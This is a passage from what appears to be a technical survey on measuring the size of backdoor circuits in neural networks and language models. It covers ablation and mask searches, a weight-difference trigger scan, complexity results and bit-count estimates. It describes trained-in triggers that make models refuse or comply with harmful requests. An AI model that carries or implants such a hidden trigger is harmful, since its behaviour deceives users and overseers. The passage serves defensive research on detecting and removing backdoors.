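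Subtracting the vector also mostly changed the wording of the answers. In the repeat, subtracting it at layer 20 of Llama-2 scored best on the exact-sentence test, with 69.5% of answers reading "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting it at layer 11 produced the most good answers, 30%, compared with 66% on requests without the trigger. In Qwen2.5, the best layer produced 21% good answers, compared with 74% without the trigger. Someone using the exact-sentence test to locate the switch in Llama-2 would have placed it nine layers too late.

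### Single heads with large effects

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects from single heads. They used the same Qwen2.5 model and nearly the same trigger phrase, but their payload was the word "Aha" before an otherwise normal answer.

A head normally gives some earlier tokens more weight than others. Lin and colleagues flattened this attention, rather than zeroing the head, by shrinking the numbers that determine the weights until every token up to the current one counted equally. The head still passes information along, but it can no longer give the trigger extra weight. In the layers that mattered most to the backdoor, flattening one head lowered the attack success rate by between 39.8% and 43.2%. For two further triggers that they added themselves, the drops ranged from 38.2% to 60.2%.

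In *Backdoor Attribution*, by contrast, zeroing the top head in Qwen2.5 left the fixed refusal at 100%. This may be because prefixing one word is easier to disrupt than producing a refusal. Another possible reason is that Lin and colleagues selected heads by how much damage ablating them did, whereas *Backdoor Attribution* gives higher ranks to heads that can produce the payload by themselves. A drop of about 40% still leaves the trigger working on more than half of the prompts, so ablating any one of these heads does not remove the backdoor.

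In the first result, every head Lin and colleagues tested had almost the same effect when flattened. This is odd, because if one head in a layer detected the trigger, flattening it should matter far more than flattening its neighbours. The drops can't be separate shares of the backdoor, because three of them add up to more than 100%. The backdoor might need every one of these heads, or the intervention might affect more than one head at a time. Qwen2.5 uses grouped attention, in which several heads share the matrix that produces their keys (the numbers they compare to determine where to attend), so shrinking a shared matrix would flatten the whole group.

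A second experiment suggests that the effect at least depends on the layer. An attacker had backdoored the model through human-feedback training, in which a model learns from ratings of its answers, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Flattening one head lowered the attack success rate by an average of 97% in layers 5 and 11, but by 19% to 28% in layers 4, 6 and 7. If the model were fragile everywhere, the drop should have been similar in neighbouring layers. But Lin and colleagues didn't measure clean accuracy after these ablations either, and they again counted a refusal as a sign that the backdoor was gone.

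They also found that the most important layer in Qwen2.5 changed from layer 18 to layer 4 after they trained the two extra triggers into the model. Flattening a single head in layer 4 lowered the original trigger's success by 72% to 99%. But the new training had also taught the model to answer the old trigger with the new triggers' response, "What can I say". The earlier and later measurements therefore probably concern different payloads, so the change may not mean that the original circuit shrank and moved.

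### Choosing the whole set at once

In *SafeSeek*, Yu and colleagues avoided ranking altogether by learning which units to delete as a group. A group search can find duplicates that a one-at-a-time search misses, since the training rewards the mask only when the trigger stops working. Their "neurons" include every output of a weight matrix, in attention as well as in the MLPs. They repeated the search with different units for a fixed-refusal backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B:

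| What the mask could delete | Share deleted | Attack success rate | Score on school maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 100% | 72.5% |
| Neurons | 0.42% | 0.0% | 72.0% |
| Heads | 3.61% | 6.6% | 72.9% |
| Heads and neurons | 1.37% of heads, 0.59% of neurons | 0.8% | 65.1% |
| Neurons, with a mask not forced to 0 or 1 during training | 0.10% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last row has the smallest count and a perfect attack success rate, but it is useless as a removal set. That model could no longer solve any of the maths problems, and its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell from 68.8% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. Using the attack success rate alone would have led to reporting a circuit a quarter of the size of the one in the second row.

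The 3.61% in the third row is 37 of the model's 1,024 heads. Ranking heads individually in Llama-2 gave a similar number, 32, but zeroing them left the rate of a fixed refusal at 69.53% by the exact-sentence test, and at about 99% in the repeat that counted every refusal. The models and triggers differ, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that the Llama-2 ranking picked the wrong heads to remove and that the circuit need not contain hundreds of heads.

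Heads alone are probably not the best units to delete for this backdoor, though. The head-only mask deleted a larger share of its units than the neuron mask and left more of the trigger working, especially on a different set of questions, where the trigger's success rate was 14.4% with the head-only mask and 0.4% with the neuron mask. A head-only search can't delete the MLPs, which Lamparth and Reuel had found to be the most important parts of the backdoor in their smaller models, so it has to stop the trigger by cutting off what the heads carry to or from the MLPs.

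*SafeSeek* covered two models and three kinds of backdoor. Its neuron masks deleted 0.08% to 0.42% of the units and left attack success rates of 0% to 15.2% on prompts like those used to find the masks. On prompts from other datasets, the highest rate was 30.1%, for a Llama-3.1 backdoor triggered by poetic phrasing.

The controls are better than in the head experiments. Yu and colleagues tested all the masked models on three general benchmarks and measured how closely the answers to triggered inputs matched normal answers, using ROUGE, a score based on shared words. For the fixed refusal in Llama-3.1, masking raised this score from 2.9% to 52.7%, close to the model's 50.1% before the backdoor was installed. A reworded refusal would not have raised the score this much. There is no comparison with random masks of the same size, though deleting 0.42% at random seems unlikely to restore normal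 answers so well.

### A circuit that remains after the trigger stops

Yu and colleagues trained a second mask to find neurons that could produce the payload with all the others switched off. These sets were much larger than the removal sets. For the fixed refusal, they contained 1.7% of the neurons in Llama-3.1, compared with 0.42% for the removal set, and 6.8% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.18%. Across all three backdoors, the larger sets ranged from 1.2% to 8.9%.

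When the payload was a fixed refusal, the isolated neurons produced it on every triggered input and almost never on clean ones. The training therefore didn't find a circuit that is permanently on, which was the earlier worry. The set is sufficient in the sense used here, although it can't answer clean inputs normally.

*SafeSeek*'s own figures don't support its description of the sufficient set and the removal set as one backdoor circuit, separate from the neurons behind normal abilities. In Llama-3.1, deleting the removal set leaves a network that no longer responds to the trigger but still contains nearly all of the sufficient set. The overlap between this remaining network and the sufficient set is 1.70% of all neurons, and the whole sufficient set is only 1.7% of the network. The paper treats the small overlap as a sign of separation, but the overlap could never have been larger than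 the sufficient set. The same is true of the other models and backdoors.

Allowing for rounding, the two sets in Llama-3.1 can share at most about 0.05% of the network's neurons, so most of the 0.42% removal set lies outside the sufficient set. This small overlap is consistent with the theorem of Hadad and colleagues, under which a removal set needs only one member in common with each sufficient set. Deleting a few shared neurons could disable this sufficient set, while the other deleted neurons may belong to alternative routes to the payload or have no role. Neurons may also work differently when more than 90% of the network is switched off, in which case the sufficient set may not be the mechanism the full model uses.

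This also explains much of the disagreement between published percentages for how much of a model a backdoor occupies. Figures of 0.42% and 1.7% can both be correct for the same trigger, because the first is the size of a removal set and the second is the size of a sufficient set. Neither search proves that its set is the smallest of its kind.

### Many layers or one direction

The largest and smallest counts both come from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026). The experiments trained backdoors into models of up to about half a billion weights, mainly SmolLM2-360M, which has 32 layers. The models learned to name capital cities and to ignore wrong suggestions from the user, but a prefix such as "Quartz ledger:" made them agree with the suggestion. Similar prefixes, such as "Quartz tally:", did not have this effect, so the models had to learn the combination of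 words.

Khilar's method looks for the trigger without running the suspicious model. It subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspicious model's and measures how strongly the difference responds to each token in the vocabulary. It then compares each response with those from ordinary fine-tuned models, because some tokens produce a large response in every fine-tune. For all 14 standard backdoors in SmolLM2 and GPT-2 Medium, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

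To test whether the weights that reveal the trigger also implement it, Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value before fine-tuning. The attack success rate was still 97%. The scan reads only the matrices that receive input in the MLPs and attention of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the layers in between kept their changes.

The trigger still worked after Khilar reset any block of four consecutive layers. When Khilar reset layers cumulatively, starting from the first, the trigger stopped working only after 7 layers in one model, 9 in another and 15 in a third. A smaller set of non-consecutive layers might have been enough, so these counts are upper bounds on how many layers must be reset. The results suggest that several layers can do the same job, like the duplicate detectors in the four-pixel example.

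Khilar then left the fine-tuned weights in place and removed their response to a single token. If u is the direction that represents the token, scaled to length 1, a projection of this kind replaces a matrix W with

W − (Wu)uᵀ

The new matrix outputs zero for u and the same output as before for any input orthogonal to u. Khilar applied the edit in layers 0 to 5 of 17 backdoored models, using the scan's top-ranked token. A model passed if the attack success rate fell below 10%, two measures of accuracy without the trigger stayed within 5 points, and perplexity on ordinary text stayed within 5%.

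| Change to the model | Average attack success rate | Average clean accuracy | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | – |
| Remove the top token's direction | 14% | 82% | 14 of 17 |
| Remove the top two tokens' directions | 18% | 73% | 10 of 17 |
| Remove the top three tokens' directions | 30% | 61% | 6 of 17 |
| Remove a random token's direction | 65% | 84% | 0 of 17 |
| Fine-tune on clean data for one epoch | 99% | 87% | 0 of 17 |

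Two of the three failures seem to come from the scan, which chose the wrong token in two models. It chose "phase", from a harmless prefix, in one model and "capital", from the questions themselves, in the other. The averages for those groups of models match what we would expect if the trigger had survived completely in these two and stopped working in the rest. With the right token, then, deleting a single direction was nearly always enough to stop the trigger from working.

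The random token served as a control. Removing its direction lowered the attack success rate by 35 points, so some of the effect of such an edit is unrelated to the trigger. It also raised perplexity by 23%, compared with 1% for the trigger's token, although removing a different random token's direction in a later test raised it by only 3.6%.

The effect of removing a token's direction depends on the token, even within a single trigger. In three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", removing the direction for "protocol" stopped the backdoor. Removing the direction for "Zen" left the backdoor intact and reduced accuracy on clean inputs, because that direction overlaps with those of ordinary tokens.

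The same backdoor therefore involves many layers but few directions. The projection keeps the token's signal from reaching the early layers, so the mechanism that responds to it can remain in many layers without being activated, whereas the reset has to remove the processing those layers perform on the signal. Khilar found that deleting the recovered token from the prompt worked about as well. Across six triggers, including "Zenith protocol:", deletion left an average attack success rate of 5%, compared with 10% for the projection.

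A count of one direction thus measures how narrow the circuit's input is. The number depends on whether the unit is a direction or a weight, since removing one direction u by subtracting (Wu)uᵀ can change every weight in each edited matrix W. Khilar also kept the token embeddings fixed during fine-tuning and tested only one artificial task, so larger models with ordinary training may not have such a narrow input.

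## Checking that the circuit found is the smallest one

Nearly every count so far is at best an upper bound. If a set of units passes a test, the smallest set that passes can't be larger, but showing that it isn't smaller requires ruling out every smaller set, unless the set has only one member, like Khilar's single direction. Wu and Wang, for example, searched a whole digit classifier and deleted 8 neurons, although deleting 2 worked almost as well. Other counts, such as the ten attention heads in the Gaperon models, come from rankings and aren't upper bounds.

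When the count is small, ruling out smaller sets takes little compute. To confirm that the digit classifier needs two deletions, one would delete each of its 560 neurons alone and check that the trigger still works every time. But the number of possible sets grows very quickly with their size. In its search over heads, *SafeSeek* deleted 37 of 1,024, and there are about 10⁶⁸ possible sets of that size.

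### Why a faster search is unlikely

A more efficient search might avoid testing all these sets. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this possibility for networks made of ordinary layers of neurons. Their basic problem starts with a network M, an input x and a number u. The task is to find a circuit C of at most u neurons that by itself gives the same output as M on x, so that C(x) = M(x), or to report that none exists.

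They prove that deciding whether such a circuit exists is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is easy. But if a method could always find the answer in polynomial time (within some fixed power of the network's size), then every problem whose solutions are easy to check could also be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

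The proof uses a network to encode the known hard problem of deciding whether any k people in a group all know one another. The network has one input neuron, a neuron for each person, a neuron for each pair who know each other, and one output neuron. A pair's neuron fires only if the neurons of both people fire, and the output fires only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons fire, which is three when k = 3. A circuit of at most eight neurons (the input, the output, three people and three pairs) can therefore make the output fire only if three people all know one another. Checking every group of three is quick, but nobody knows an efficient method for the problem when k can be large.

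Finding a removal set is also hard. Adolfi and colleagues prove that deciding whether ablating at most u neurons can change the output on x is NP-complete, even without requiring the network to behave the same on clean inputs.

Matching the network on every possible input is harder still than matching it on one. That problem is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains questions of the form "is there a circuit such that, for every input, the outputs agree?" Detecting a backdoor has the same form, with a trigger in place of the circuit. Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that backdoor detection is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks when the trigger's values come from a finite set.

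An approximate answer would be enough for most purposes, but Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of approximation. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one arbitrarily close to it in percentage terms. These results don't rule out a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size. Restricting the search to shallow networks or small circuits doesn't remove the difficulty.

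All of this concerns the worst case, so a particular backdoored classifier may be easy to search. Adolfi and colleagues accept that training could produce networks whose structure makes this search easier, but they think the evidence so far is against it.

### What a search can establish

Since proving that a circuit is the smallest is usually out of reach, it helps to know which weaker property a search has established. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four:

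| Property of a circuit that passes the test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one known unit whose removal makes the circuit fail |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit makes it fail |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any unit or group of units makes it fail |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit in the network passes with fewer units |

A common kind of automated search deletes one component at a time and keeps the deletion if the behaviour barely changes. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this method is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which may still contain many superfluous units.

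Local minimality is a stronger property, but it can also mislead. Suppose the attacker's class needs a push of 8 and a circuit has three neurons. The first, a detector, adds 10 on triggered pictures only, the second adds 10 on every picture, and the third subtracts 10 on every picture. Removing either the detector or the second neuron leaves a push of 0 on triggered pictures, so the trigger fails. Removing the third leaves a push of 10 on clean pictures, so the payload appears on those too. Every neuron therefore looks necessary, even though the detector works without the other two.

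If adding units to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, a single pass is enough to make a circuit subset-minimal, meaning that no smaller subset of it is sufficient. Each unit is removed in turn and left out if the remaining circuit is still sufficient. This takes 37 tests for a circuit of 37 heads. The result may still not be the smallest circuit in the network. For example, eight detectors that each push the output by 1 form a subset-minimal circuit even if the same network contains one detector that pushes it by 10.

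### Different circuits that pass the same test

A network may also have several circuits of the same size, or several that share no units. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on toy tasks, using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations, a result Yavuz (2026) discusses in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

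A language model has too many possible circuits to list, so Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of them. The test used two-step questions, such as a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. Yavuz copied the neurons' activations from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is into the run on the two-step question. The answer counted as flipped if the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar".

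| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the *Lion King* question | Smallest subset across all flipped questions | Flipped questions with two disjoint subsets that each work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 |

Flipping an answer rarely required patching all 12 chosen neurons, although they would count as the circuit by the usual standard because patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. In 17 of the 28 flipped questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer alone. Yavuz identified these subsets from the scores of the two answers and didn't check them by generating text. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, but Yavuz chose the cut-off for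 this comparison after seeing some of the results.

The sizes in the table are exact for the 12 neurons Yavuz chose, but they are upper bounds for the whole model because a smaller set could include other neurons.

Disjoint circuits give a lower bound on size. If a trigger has three sufficient sets that share no units, every removal set must include at least one unit from each, so it has at least three units. Likewise, the smallest sufficient set has at least as many units as there are disjoint removal sets. This bound can be loose. If eight of ten identical detectors must fire, the smallest sufficient set has eight units, but there are only three disjoint removal sets. The bound also fails if adding units can stop a sufficient set from working, as in Masiak and colleagues' adapters.

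Backup units also complicate the count. Yavuz cites attention heads that take over when others fail, and evidence that later layers of a language model can compensate for an ablated layer, which researchers call the Hydra effect. Unlike a duplicate detector, a backup may do nothing until the main unit fails, so recording activations on ordinary triggered inputs won't reveal it. To find backups, one can ablate the main units, run the triggered inputs again and see which other units now contribute more. A removal set has to include enough of these backups to stop the trigger, so it can be larger than the set of units that carry the trigger when nothing is ablated.

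### How the test changes the size

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how much an ablation's result depends on the value that replaces a unit's output. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-choice questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected 12 neurons by how much zeroing them hurt the correct answer. Zeroing all 12 reduced the correct answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, the reduction was 24%.

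But replacing the same 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, or with an average, changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same output on every question. Their typical magnitude was 2.53, and they typically deviated from their average by only 0.12. Zeroing them removed a constant that the rest of the model relied on, much as deleting a bias would. Of these three replacements, only zeroing makes the group look like a circuit that one can search for smaller circuits, because the other two have almost no effect to explain.

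A backdoor search that zeroes units could pick up neurons whose output is the same on every input, because removing that constant can weaken the payload even if it has nothing to do with the trigger. Resampling avoids this error by replacing a neuron's activation with its activation on another input. But it can miss a trigger detector if the other input also contains the trigger, because a perfect detector has the same output on every triggered input and the replacement changes nothing. The replacement has to come from a matched untriggered input.

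The size of the smallest circuit also depends on the success threshold, as the half-working triggers in the four-pixel example showed. Hadad and colleagues allow the test to be, for instance, that the circuit's output differs from the full network's by less than τ. Raising τ lets more circuits pass, so the smallest one can shrink but never grow. A researcher can therefore make a circuit look small by choosing a large τ. Reporting sizes at several thresholds guards against this.

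A circuit can also be specific to the inputs used to find it. Yavuz's groups kept their effect when the same question was worded differently, but had much weaker effects on other questions. In *SafeSeek*, a head mask that nearly stopped a trigger on one set of prompts worked less well on another. Changing the inputs can also make a search return different units for the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, controlled changes to the inputs produced circuits that had different parts but were functionally interchangeable. If two searches find different circuits for the same trigger, testing each circuit on the other's inputs would show whether the difference matters.

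A search for the smallest circuit can cover one layer or the whole network. The true minimum for the whole network can't be larger than the minimum for one layer, because every set of units in that layer is also a candidate in the wider search. If the wider search returns more units than the single-layer search at the same threshold, it has missed a smaller set.

### Whether neurons are the right thing to count

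Counting neurons makes most sense if each neuron has its own function, but in 2023 the usual view was that many don't. Anthropic (2023) described neurons as a poor unit for understanding a network because many respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is any property the network represents, such as "this text is French". Features that rarely occur together can share neurons without interfering much, and each feature corresponds to a direction across many neurons.

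Superposition would make neuron counts misleading. Suppose a trigger's direction has a value of 0.1 on each of 100 neurons, which also carry parts of other features. A later unit whose weights match this direction receives 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Ablating one neuron lowers this to 0.99, so testing neurons one at a time would show almost no effect. Ablating all 100 stops the trigger but damages the other features. The trigger occupies 100 neurons but only one direction, and the neuron count mostly reflects how the network stores features.

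Recent evidence suggests that neurons are less tangled than this. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that researchers misread the best-known examples of superposition. In one, an image network seemed to store a car feature in a set of unrelated dog neurons for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata found that no later neuron reads that combination. Cammarata also estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the cutoff for counting weak activations and on how broadly a job is defined.

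In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output, not only at what makes it fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in an 8-billion-weight Llama model fires on unrelated inputs about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel's author, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

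These findings make it more reasonable to count neurons, but they don't imply that the count will be small. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, most of them related to the fact. A neuron with a single function isn't necessarily part of a dedicated circuit either, since one that always adds French words can serve both a trigger and ordinary French. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap studied fine-tuned models, including some with backdoors, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in earlier training, which would favour shared circuits.

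Percentages of neurons are hard to compare between models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised blocks of one large Qwen model, and its prediction error (loss) rose by 2.9%. With the same limit on the error, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rose about twentyfold. A trigger circuit could also take up a smaller share of a larger model while containing more neurons, so a report should give both the share and the number.

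For a backdoor, directions are also worth counting alongside neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. If a trigger needs hundreds of neurons but only one direction, that is a finding about this particular trigger, and both counts are worth keeping.

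### Reporting a size

A search for a circuit can return a plausible one even when none exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to predict social emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper also notes that several interpretability methods produce convincing explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights. The following procedure guards against this and the other errors described above.

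1. **Unit.** State what was counted, which layers the search covered, and both the number and the share of units in the circuit.
2. **Intervention.** Give the value that replaced each ablated output. Use values from matched untriggered inputs where possible, and repeat the test with zeros or averages to see whether the size changes.
3. **Both sets.** Report a removal set and a sufficient set, with the attack success rate and clean accuracy for each. Remove units from each set one at a time to see whether any are superfluous, and repeat the search at several thresholds.
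4. **False-trigger rate.** Measure it for the isolated sufficient set as well as the full network, since a circuit that always produces the payload would otherwise pass. Judge whole answers, so that a reworded payload still counts.
5. **Random sets.** Ablate many random sets of the same size, drawn from the same layers in the same proportions. Yavuz's capital-city neurons passed this control without carrying anything specific to the question, so it can't replace the check in step 2.
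6. **Clean twin.** Run the same search on a network trained in the same way without the backdoor. For a fine-tuned language model, the twin should have had the same fine-tuning without the trigger, since a comparison with the original model would also pick up ordinary effects of fine-tuning.
7. **Seeds.** Train several backdoored networks from different random seeds, and run the search several times on each. Report the range of sizes and how many units the repeated searches of one network have in common.

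## Converting a count of neurons or weights into bits

Even carefully checked counts are hard to compare because their units differ so much in size. Ten attention heads in the 8-billion-weight Gaperon model, for example, contain over 10 million weights. Converting counts of heads and weights into bits puts them on the same scale. It also lets us compare the circuit with the information in the trigger.

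### Two-part codes

A description length depends on a code, which is an agreed way to turn messages into strings of 0s and 1s. Naming one of n equally likely options takes log2 n bits, so naming one of ten digit classes takes about 3.3 bits. If the options aren't equally likely, an efficient code uses log2(1/p) bits for an option with probability p, so more likely options get shorter strings.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, describe neural networks with a two-part code. The sender first transmits a model and then the data, encoded with the model's help:

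total length = L(model) + L(data given the model)

Suppose the receiver already has an ordinary classifier and 1,000 pictures with a trigger, and needs the attacker's label for each. If the classifier gives that label a probability of 1 in 1,000, each label takes about 10 bits to send, or about 10,000 bits in total. The sender could instead use, say, 60 bits to describe the trigger and its payload, after which the labels need almost no bits. This saves bits once there are more than six pictures. The same trade-off determines how precisely to send a network's weights, since extra precision is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the weights.

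Most of the bits needed to describe a network have nothing to do with the trigger. At 16 bits per weight, the 8-billion-weight Gaperon model takes up 128 billion bits, nearly all of them for ordinary language. The relevant measure is the conditional description length, the number of extra bits needed to specify the backdoored network once the rest of the network is given. For the four-pixel detector, these bits specify which four of the image's 784 pixels matter (34 bits), the target class (3.3 bits) and the form of the neuron.

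The number of bits depends on which model the backdoored one is compared with. For a fine-tuned model, the natural choice is the model before fine-tuning. A clean model trained from a different random seed would be a bad choice, because almost all of its weights would differ for reasons unrelated to the trigger, and a weight-by-weight comparison would count them all.

### Naming the units and filling them in

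If a circuit has k units out of N, and the contents of each unit take b bits, one way to describe it has length

log2 C(N, k) + k·b

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from N. The first term names the units and the second specifies what is in them. (If the receiver doesn't know k, sending it costs at most about log2 N bits more.)

For a removal set, the bit count is an upper limit on the backdoor's conditional description length given the rest of the network, because putting the deleted units back restores the backdoor. For a sufficient set, it is the description length of a separate small network that responds to the trigger on its own.

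Three cases show how differently the two terms behave. The first is the ten heads that stood out in the Gaperon experiments. The second is the ResNet-20 pruned to 99.97% sparsity, which keeps about 81 of its 270,000 weights. The third is the 256-channel last convolutional layer of the speech network that Liu and colleagues pruned. They don't report how many of those channels served the trigger, so the count of ten used here is an assumption.

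| Circuit | Bits to name the units | Weights inside | Bits for the weights at 8 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,024 heads | 78 | over 10 million | over 80 million |
| 81 of 270,000 weights | 1,060 | 81 | 648 |
| 10 of 256 channels | 58 | 34,560 | 276,480 |

There are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten heads from 1,024, so identifying the ten takes about 78 bits, the base-2 logarithm of that number. This is enough only for someone who already has the model, because it doesn't include the heads' query and output matrices, which contain about a million weights per head. Identifying a channel in the speech network similarly leaves out its filter of 384 × 3 × 3 = 3,456 weights.

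In the pruned network, by contrast, identifying each surviving weight takes about 13 bits, more than its value takes at 8-bit precision. A better code might reduce this. For example, if all 81 weights were among the 432 in the first layer, identifying all of them would take under 300 bits in total. But the description may be missing the network's 1,376 normalisation parameters. At 8 bits each, they would add about 11,000 bits, over six times as much as everything else in that row.

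The figure of 8 bits per weight is also an assumption. A trigger might still work if only the sign of each weight is kept, which takes one bit. To choose b for a particular circuit, one has to round its weights more and more coarsely and check when the attack success rate falls or the false-trigger rate rises.

### What the switch has to store

We can also start from the trigger and calculate how much information a network needs to recognise it. *Gaperon* uses the Llama 3.1 tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Specifying one token takes log2(128,256) = 16.97 bits, so an arbitrary string of nine tokens takes about 153 bits.

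The French trigger consists of three Latin words rather than arbitrary characters, so a receiver with a list of 30,000 such words could identify them in order from 45 bits. Kulumba and colleagues found that the model responds almost equally well to five of the six word orders, so the description only has to identify a group of five strings instead of one, which saves log2 5 = 2.3 bits.

*ImpNet* (2022), which hides backdoors in compiled networks, also measures triggers in bits, calculating a trigger's entropy to show that a defender is unlikely to come across it by chance. Its example text trigger involves seven choices with nine options each, or just over 22 bits, and the sequence never appeared in a Wikipedia dataset. An image trigger of 10 by 10 pixels in three colours has 300 bits.

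But a network can detect a trigger without storing all of it, provided that it may sometimes respond to other inputs. Suppose that there are M possible triggers, all equally likely, and that the detector may accept at most a share ε of the M strings. A description of m bits can distinguish at most 2^m detectors. Each detector accepts at most εM strings, so all of them together can cover at most 2^m · εM possible triggers. To cover all M, we need

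2^m · εM ≥ M, and therefore m ≥ log2(1/ε)

For a false-trigger rate of one in a million, this is 20 bits.

A simple code nearly reaches this limit. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a long list of random tests, each accepting a fraction ε of all strings. The sender then gives the number of the first test that the trigger passes. On average this number is about 1/ε, which takes about log2(1/ε) bits to write. The length of the trigger doesn't matter, so 20 bits are enough for nine tokens or for a 300-bit image pattern.

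This calculation doesn't count the bits needed to describe the list of tests, and a real network also needs weights to carry out its test. The limit therefore covers only the information specific to this trigger. It also assumes that any of the M strings could have been the trigger. A trigger with a simple description, such as "any Latin", might need fewer bits.

The false-trigger rate, and therefore the number of bits, depends on which inputs one tests. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the trigger's nine tokens, the model still favoured French on 12% of prompts. If any order could have been the trigger, rejecting the other 88% requires only about 3 bits of information about the order (log2(1/0.12)), while storing the exact order of nine different tokens would take 18.5 bits.

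A small test can't establish a very low false-trigger rate. If a network produces no false triggers on 1,000 untriggered inputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), which corresponds to a detector of only 8 bits. Supporting a claim of one in a million takes about 3 million untriggered inputs with no false triggers.

### How much a parameter can hold

To convert a count of weights into bits, we need to know how much information each weight can store. A computer may use 16 or 32 bits for a weight, but training can't make use of all of them. The newest estimates, in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026), come from training models to memorise random text.

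Tan and colleagues trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048, so a token carries 11 bits and a sequence carries 704. Random tokens follow no general pattern, so a trained model that encodes a sequence in 500 bits must have stored 204 bits about that sequence. Tan and colleagues increased the number of sequences until the total number of stored bits stopped rising, then divided that total by the number of trained parameters.

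Full fine-tuning of a model with 2.2 million parameters stored 3.95 bits per parameter. LoRA adapters on the same model stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter, and the totals were still rising slowly when training ended. Adapters on the MLPs stored 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on the attention layers, and over four times as much in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The same number of weights may therefore have quite different capacities in MLP and attention layers.

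Other measurements give figures in the same range or lower. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method and found about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-style models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) attributes an earlier estimate of 2 bits, based on synthetic facts, to Allen-Zhu and Li. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained only 0.78 bits using random labels instead of random text. All of these figures are averages over many parameters in models trained to store as much as possible, so they don't apply to any particular weight.

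At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, 38 to 77 parameters could hold the 153 bits of an arbitrary nine-token string, and 5 to 10 could hold the 20 bits of a one-in-a-million detector. The counts from the experiments are mostly far larger:

| Circuit | Capacity at 2 to 4 bits per weight | Minimum capacity compared with a 20-bit detector |
|---|---|---|
| 81 weights of the pruned ResNet-20 | 162 to 324 bits | 8 times |
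| 10 channels of the speech network | 69,000 to 138,000 bits | about 3,500 times |
| 10 heads of the 8-billion-weight model | over 20 million bits | over a million times |

A count of channels or heads is a very loose upper limit on the information in a trigger. Only the pruned network comes close to the amount a detector needs, and the choice of which 81 weights remain may carry more information than their values do.

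Tan and colleagues also show how little of its capacity a model may use. They fine-tuned an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems. At 2 bits per parameter it could have held over 4 million bits, but it stored only about 193 bits specific to those examples. (This leaves out what it learned about addition in general.)

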